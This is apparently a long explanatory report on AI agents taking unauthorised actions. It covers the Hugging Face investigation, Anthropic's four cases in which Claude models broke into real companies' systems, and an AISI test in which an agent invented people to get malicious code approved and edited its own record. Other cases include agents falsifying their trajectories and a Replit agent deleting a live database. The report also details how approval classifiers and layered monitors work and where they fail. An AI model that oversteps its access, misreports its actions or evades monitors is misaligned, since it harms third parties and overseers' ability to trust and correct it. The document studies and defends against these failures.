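The later visits changed the findings considerably. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 trajectories it had selected, which later turned out to contain only about 30% of the messages about the attack. The investigators pointed out the gap, and OpenAI provided a much larger set for the third visit. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them. They learned only on this visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of the record of their own actions, so a report based on the two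 days originally planned would not have included this finding.

The investigators' main limitation was scope. They and OpenAI agreed to cover 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the trajectories came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the training in May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. As a result, the account of the missed warnings, including the decision of 27 June, comes from OpenAI alone.

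OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. They could not run the research model themselves. Many trajectories were millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that Sol had lied, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

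The two reports differ most on whether the agents' records can be trusted. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false results in at least 96 of the trajectories OpenAI had given them, about 7%, all apparently small tests. The companies' records may differ from the copies the investigators read. Or OpenAI may mean that no agent altered an entry after the event, and the investigators found no such alterations either. Neither report settles the question, which affects both because they rely on those records for their accounts of what the agents did.

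## Unauthorised actions reported by Anthropic, Google and Meta

Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI's, have acted against outside organisations without permission. Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May 2026, and Meta reported a case in August. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July and a fourth in September. It also re-ran parts of its cases under changed conditions, which helps to assess the two usual explanations, that the test was badly set up or that the model was disposed to overstep.

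### Three breaches in old test runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three cases. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

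In each case, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but Claude could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that block dangerous hacking in its products.

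Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then found a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded users' data, deleted an account and continued until the system stopped responding. The model attacked the same company in three other runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

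Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages for malware. One of these companies leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated.

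The third case involved an internal research model. The test environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours, a fault that would not have appeared in a shorter run. While looking for the target, the model broke into an unrelated company's system, which it mistook for another part of the exercise. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

The three cases involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic searched. That rate is a poor guide to the risk once a model is online, because Anthropic doesn't report how many runs reached the internet and left other people's systems alone.

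In July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to think that whatever they found was simulated. The company was also somewhat encouraged by the third case, because the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

### A fourth case and a different explanation

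The first search missed some of the runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they included a fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, and it tried seven more times later in the run. Unable to end the task, it kept looking for a solution, broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

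Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is reassuring about similar cases, but the search was tuned to signs of internet access and could have missed other kinds of unauthorised action.

The September assessment also revised the July explanation. Anthropic now thinks the models showed two faults: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in favour of what it is already doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The company regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet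 as intended.

### What happened when Anthropic changed the evidence

A model might reasonably begin a hacking test by assuming that everything in it is simulated. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 such environments are. If the model then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds are still about 100 to 1 in favour of a simulation. After three independent observations of this kind, the odds of simulated to real are

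999 : 10^3

or about even. After a fourth, the chance that the internet is real is about 91%. So the false statement in the prompt can excuse a model's first mistakes much better than its later ones. Each of the runs in the four cases lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed each result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which classed 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so for about 1%.

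The company also used *resampling*, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in an old run after editing what it has seen. Adding stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, with or without the new evidence. If a false belief had been the main cause, the attacks should have become rarer as the model expressed more doubt. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route, though it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those reruns.

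Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so further evidence of this made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which it acted against the company from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were only reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero. Telling a model that its target is real may therefore not be enough to stop it if it assumes that it has permission.

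When rerun from the point where it had originally stopped, the research model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which makes its original decision to stop less encouraging. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions depend heavily on earlier ones, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might have continued indefinitely. But when Anthropic gave it a permitted way to abandon a broken task, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target. The earlier Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to use the same option.

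In July, Anthropic thought that a prompt explaining which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The reruns make this less certain. When a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped at once 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came after the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model cases. A rule might work better at the start of a run than in the middle of an attack, though this experiment didn't test that. Even then, it would probably need repeating over a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

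Compaction also changed how often the model acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model about this. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to almost zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise, but the second summary may have left out some of the reasoning that had made the model confident.

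These experiments are limited because they restart a model partway through a run in which it, or another model, has already misbehaved. In the longer reruns, another copy of Claude simulates the results of the tested model's commands, and other models classify most of the answers. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found weak signs of doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down, but considers this evidence inconclusive.

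### Different models in the same test

Anthropic built simulated tests to compare its models. In the first, the model could solve a hacking task only by going outside the permitted scope. In the second, it had ordinary coding work that it could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox. For the first test, the table gives the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. For the second, it gives the share in which each model tried to leave the sandbox.

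| Model | Severely harmful action, hacking test | Attempt to leave the sandbox, coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A faulty set-up alone can't explain a range from 12% to 82%, because every model faced the same kind of test. The models also differ in more than general recklessness. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox during coding work, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking tests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models in both tests, although Sonnet 4.6 has a higher figure for leaving the sandbox.

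The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another model ran each test and tried to bring out misbehaviour. The models that misbehaved in the hacking test always thought, correctly, that something about the situation was fake, so Anthropic can't tell from this test how they would behave on the real internet.

Changes in training are better evidence of a disposition. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment results were within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. OpenAI had a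 similar difficulty with persistence.

In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with more tasks of this kind. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. In another experiment, researchers trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to reward hack. It attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. Within each experiment, the models took the same test and differed only in their training.

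### Milder overstepping in training and everyday tasks

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the four cases is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The sandbox results are a reason for caution about this view, because they came from tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration. The agent porting the billing program could easily meet a similar obstacle.

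Anthropic's system cards had already described milder forms of both faults. Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials without permission. Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

In Anthropic's training records, between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training, contained mild biased reasoning, in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. In 42% of Mythos 5's flagged episodes, the model decided that the tests would not check for the violation, which was the most common form. In one task, Mythos 5 had no credit card of its own and paid for a ticket with a colleague's, writing that it was in a sandbox anyway. Risky or dishonest acts that Mythos 5 excused in this way occurred in about one training episode in 4,000, mostly in a group of faulty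 tasks whose intended solution was unavailable.

These rates can't be applied to the work Anthropic's staff give Claude, because training contains more broken tasks than a normal working day, and the colleague and the credit card in that example were not real. However, a model that learns to excuse its actions because nothing is real may make the same excuse when the situation is real.

### Nineteen actions in a British test

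The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a case in the same week as Anthropic's first disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers, as OpenAI had for ExploitGym.

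In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it says in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

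Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The difference fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was unusually willing to overstep, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by one agent.

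AISI's set-up was also faulty. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI had not forbidden the agents to use the internet against real people, because it had thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training.

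The case also limits what one can conclude from Anthropic's assurances. In the four cases it investigated, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide its actions or work with other agents. In AISI's test, however, the same model, Mythos 5, edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, and left help for other agents. Anthropic plans a separate assessment of those runs.

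METR (2026), however, reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. But AISI has no model to sell, and Anthropic's second account was considerably less flattering than its first.

### Telling a bad set-up from a bad disposition

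The four Anthropic cases are not independent evidence, because Irregular built the tests in all of them, as SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* points out. One mistake about internet access could therefore affect every run. How much the Google and Meta cases add depends partly on who built their tests. AISI's evidence is more independent because the institute opened internet access on purpose, but most of it comes from a model that also appears in Anthropic's cases.

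Both explanations can be true. The faulty tests gave the models an opportunity to act without authorisation, and the differences between models in the same test suggest that training affects how they use it. A sealed test would have protected the outside companies from any of these models, but it would not have made Mythos 5 more likely to stop on a network that really was open, as AISI's was.

To tell how much the set-up and the models' training each contributed, a developer would have to vary the set-up and the model independently. It could give several models the same long task, first with a false statement about the internet, no stated limits and no way to give up, and then with these faults corrected one at a time. If all the models behaved well once the faults were corrected, the set-up would be the better explanation. If some still overstepped, the cause would lie more in their training.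 Anthropic's reruns do part of this, but they start in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong.

Simulated tests can't fully settle the matter as long as models notice the simulation. Records of ordinary internal work would help more, because the systems there are real and nobody has told the model otherwise. For each model, the records would have to include the runs in which it met a restriction and stopped. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, so METR may be able to count how often Claude reached the internet and did no harm.

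## Deciding when an agent must ask permission

A harness can make an agent ask its user for permission before certain actions, but this works badly on long runs. If the agent porting the billing program needs permission for every command, it waits whenever its user is asleep or in a meeting. With blanket permission, it can work through the night, but it could also delete the customer database without anyone checking the command first.

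Requiring approval for every step can also fail as a check, because people who get many requests tend to approve them without reading, a tendency called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

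An experiment in the August post provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the early rate may have been low because the testers were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Someone looking after a real company's database would probably read more carefully, at least at first.

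Users also switch off permission requests. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which covers almost anything a program can do.

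### What usage data show

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy drew on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Anthropic can't reliably link those actions into sessions.

Claude Code's longest turns grew longer smoothly across model releases. If better models had been the only cause, Anthropic would have expected a jump at each launch. The smooth growth suggests that users also came to trust the product more and gave it more ambitious tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

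Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. According to Anthropic, new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that users can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

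This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that experienced users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, which is unlikely overnight. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

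Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops don't require anyone to be watching, although Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Usage logs record that a user approved an action, but not whether the user read it first or what a rejected action would have done. For agents built by other companies, Anthropic often can't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed the result later. It estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the sampled actions. This is an upper bound, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8% of the nearly one million sampled, appeared irreversible.

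### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code's *auto mode* uses a classifier to decide whether to approve actions. In March, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with special instructions. Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would allow. In one case from the company's internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

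An action goes through these steps:

1. The harness allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. It sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the starting of subagents. The first stage answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking.
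4. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. If the classifier refuses, the agent gets the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal.
6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no screen on which to ask, it ends the process.

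The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. Anthropic also removes the results of commands, because a web page or file may contain *prompt injection*, text planted to hijack the agent. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. The drawback of this design is that the classifier can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic accepted this partly because the classifier did worse on overeager actions when nothing was removed.

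The classifier must decide whether the user authorised this particular action, not just whether the action serves the user's goal. It first checks the action against more than 20 rules that prohibit things like irreversible deletion, sending data outside, switching off logs and changing shared systems. It then checks a short list of exceptions, and finally what the user asked for. In the billing job, a request to tidy up the test data would not authorise the agent to empty a table that other programs use.

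Subagents need an extra check because their instructions come from the main agent but look like a user's orders to a classifier that monitors only the subagent. The classifier therefore reviews the task when the main agent delegates it, and the subagent's whole history when the results come back.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together:

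| Test set | Number of actions | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from staff sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for a long run and also the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It advises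 against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with auto mode.

An outside stress test found a much higher rate. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which used 128 scenarios that varied how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Of 142 actions that went beyond the user's authorisation, auto mode let 115 through, or 81%. The classifier let through 70.3% of those that reached it. These figures imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, presumably because the harness had allowed them in one of the first two steps.

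The two results are compatible because the test sets differ. Anthropic's 52 actions were all cases that somebody had noticed, since either an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. More ambiguous cases are probably harder for both classifiers and people. The miss rate in ordinary use depends on how often users' requests are ambiguous, which neither test measures.

### A worked comparison

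Suppose that agents make 100,000 requests and 100 of them would do harm. All the rates in this example are invented. Inattentive users refuse only 10% of the harmful requests, so the number that pass is

100 × 0.90 = 90

A classifier that misses 15% lets through

100 × 0.15 = 15

With blanket permission, all 100 get through. A careful person who catches 95% would let through only five, fewer than the classifier. But reviewing every request at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks.

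If the classifier also blocks 0.5% of the 99,900 harmless requests, it produces about 500 false alarms alongside 85 correct refusals, so only about one refusal in seven is right. If every refusal went to the user, the user might soon start to override them without reading them, so it helps that most go back to the agent instead.

An agent that keeps trying weakens the protection, as it does with a sandbox. If the classifier's errors are independent, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of three harmful requests gets through, which is a good reason to stop an agent after a few refusals. The benefit also shrinks if automatic approval leads people to run more agents. With six times as many requests, the classifier would let through 90 harmful actions, as many as the inattentive users did. Anthropic reports that its business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests,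 which is far less than the growth needed to cancel the benefit.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through, so a tired person adds little as a second check after the classifier.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's equivalent, released in April 2026, starts from a sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, edit the project and run local commands without asking. It must request permission for anything else, such as reaching a blocked website. *Auto-review* sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues argue for this separation because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval rule as another obstacle.

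In an illustrative example, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that has access to more information than Anthropic's. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also read files to fill gaps. This reviewer can check where the agent found the name of a job, but it may also read a planted instruction or a persuasive excuse. No published test compares the two designs using the same model and actions.

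After a refusal, Codex gets the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result another way. The harness interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a refused action, but the approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse it.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. OpenAI uses this figure to measure how little the reviewer obstructs users, but warns in the same post that users approve commands without understanding them. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been actions users should have refused.

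OpenAI also warns that Auto-review is not a security guarantee, and that its own testers misled it. The reviewer does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox. It evaluates each request separately, so it can miss a harmful sequence of ordinary steps, as OpenAI found with its long-running research model.

### From an option to the default

At launch, Anthropic offered auto mode only on Team plans and required an administrator to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps.

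Anthropic also changed the classifier. It should now never approve certain kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private place. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier before and after some of these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second round included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which makes the improvement more convincing.

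Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence for the new default. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may do different work from those who chose auto mode. The figures also don't show how often harm occurs in unflagged sessions.

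Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare its product with OpenAI's on prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weaker evidence about automatic approval than it seems, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models without auto mode. Auto-review made a bigger difference for Sol, lowering the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

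OpenAI first ran Auto-review on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model. By July it was using a model built for the purpose, according to the independent blogger Vaughan (2026). A month later, Vaughan reported in *Codex CLI v0.147.0* that a new command-line option hands approvals to the reviewer and that the older "full-auto" option had ended.

### The Replit database and the limits of instructions

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, a service for building and hosting software, deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, described the incident in posts on X. He was building an application with the agent and had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a command that wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When Lemkin asked about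 the missing data, the agent acknowledged that it had acted without permission. It also told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he did.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly that this should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one. The company would also improve how backups are restored, make the agent consult Replit's documentation, and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

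Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation. The agent could still change the live database, so the data were safe only as long as the model followed the instruction. With separate databases, an agent that forgets, misreads or reasons its way around the instruction still can't reach the customers' records. Making data easier to restore limits the damage if something else fails. The documentation change is weaker because it again depends on the agent making good use of what it reads.

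An approval request might have saved the database if Lemkin had read it, and a classifier might have blocked the command. A technical limit doesn't depend on a person's or a classifier's judgment. Claude Code lets users write such limits as deny rules, which apply even in the mode that skips nearly all other checks, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Codex blocks network access by default and lets the agent write only inside the project, and the operating system enforces both restrictions. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires this sandbox, allows connections to expected destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

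Technical limits are crude, though, and they leave gaps. Blocking network access prevents the agent from uploading private data, but also from downloading software it needs, so someone has to decide on exceptions. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* says that by default the agent can read most files on the machine, which may include passwords. A harmful change inside the project can also take effect when the user later runs the program outside the sandbox.

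For the billing program, the company could give the agent a copy of the database and no password for the live one, let a classifier judge unfamiliar downloads, and leave the final switch to the new program to a person. That person would then make a few important decisions instead of thousands of small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests for single actions. Users may reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, but the rejections suggest that people read a plan before they answer.

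## Monitoring whole runs

A classifier that judges one request at a time can miss a problem in a run where every step looks ordinary. OpenAI therefore also uses models that read whole runs. At first it mainly monitored the coding agents its own staff use and many of its most advanced RL training runs. After the Hugging Face incident, it extended the monitoring to all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools.

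### Reviewing the staff's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It received everything the coding agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought and its use of tools. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

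The monitor found agents that disguised commands, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. In one odd case, something, probably an automatic script, asked a model for the time hundreds of times. The model eventually answered with orders of its own, as if to take control of whatever was asking. OpenAI thought this was more like extreme confusion than a serious hijacking attempt.

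OpenAI sorted what it found into broad frequency categories, such as rare and never. It had seen no real case of sabotage, scheming or *sandbagging* (deliberately performing worse than the model can). Overall, it found that models were too eager to work around restrictions to achieve the user's goal, especially when the request inadvertently encouraged this.

The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, as well as others. This is a fairly easy test, because employees report only what they notice. When a reader asked how the monitor would do against attacks designed to evade it, an OpenAI researcher replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack. At the time, the models' reasoning was easy to monitor and seemed hard for them to control, so a model that planned an attack would probably reveal it in its reasoning. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra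 made it much less safe to assume this.

Another reader objected that a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. The researcher accepted the concern but thought the most powerful models were still the best monitors, partly because models usually misbehaved by obsessing over finishing the task. OpenAI also had older models check the same runs. In a milder form of the problem, a monitor adopts the point of view of the agent it is reading about, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did with the Hugging Face trajectories.

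### Extending the monitoring in August

In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 7 August, it decided that Astra, which was not yet public, might have critical cyber capabilities, and from then on it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring whole runs adds about 20% to the compute they use for inference, which means running a model to produce output. If a group of agents uses 1,000 processors, the monitors need about 200 more. The percentage varies a lot between kinds of training and evaluation.

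The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects concerning activity. The 30 minutes don't include the time detection takes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it immediately pages the safety, security and research teams.

### The four layers

OpenAI described the system in more detail on 29 October. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, the system uses little computing at the first stage and more at each later one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains what happens at each stage.

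Suppose that the agent porting the billing program finds a colleague's password in a settings file and uses it to log in to another machine. *Layer 0* consists of activation probes, which look for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. In the simplest kind of probe, the score is

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

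where the a's are activations and the w's are weights learned from examples of good and bad behaviour. The probe raises a flag when s exceeds a threshold. This is cheap because the model has already computed the activations, so OpenAI can run its probes on every token. It has tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, which also means more false alarms.

A probe may not recognise a kind of misbehaviour that was missing from its training examples, and OpenAI is still studying how well its probes do this. It therefore sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag to the next layer as well. If the probes missed some new behaviour completely, the chance that at least one of n cases would reach the next layer is

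1 − 0.95^n

which is about 51% for 14 cases and 95% for 59. The sample would therefore probably reveal a new habit but not a single disaster. It also gives OpenAI a way to estimate how much the probes miss. If the next layer found three real problems in the sample, there would be roughly 60 in all the unflagged traffic.

The most advanced RL runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to *layer 1*, a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. In the billing job, it would see the agent pick up the password and would probably flag the login, because nothing in the recent conversation permits it.

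*Layer 2* is an agent that investigates the flagged case. It can read the monitored agent's available history across all context windows, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. It might find that the colleague told the agent to use that password on Monday, before the last compaction, which would make the flag a false alarm. If nobody gave permission, the investigator reconstructs what the agent did and passes the case on.

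OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator at this stage. A security investigator looks for cases that may require someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Either could make mistakes that a person would not. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, summarises work from January 2026 in which automated auditors working alone missed subtle sabotage, and people had to read the transcripts to find it.

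*Layer 3* covers sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and RL runs. It compares the agent's transcript with other evidence, such as network logs, system records and earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For the billing agent, the other machine's records would show whether the login succeeded and what the agent copied. This helps because a transcript can be wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified some of the results in their own trajectories, but it would be harder for an agent to also change the records of a separate network device.

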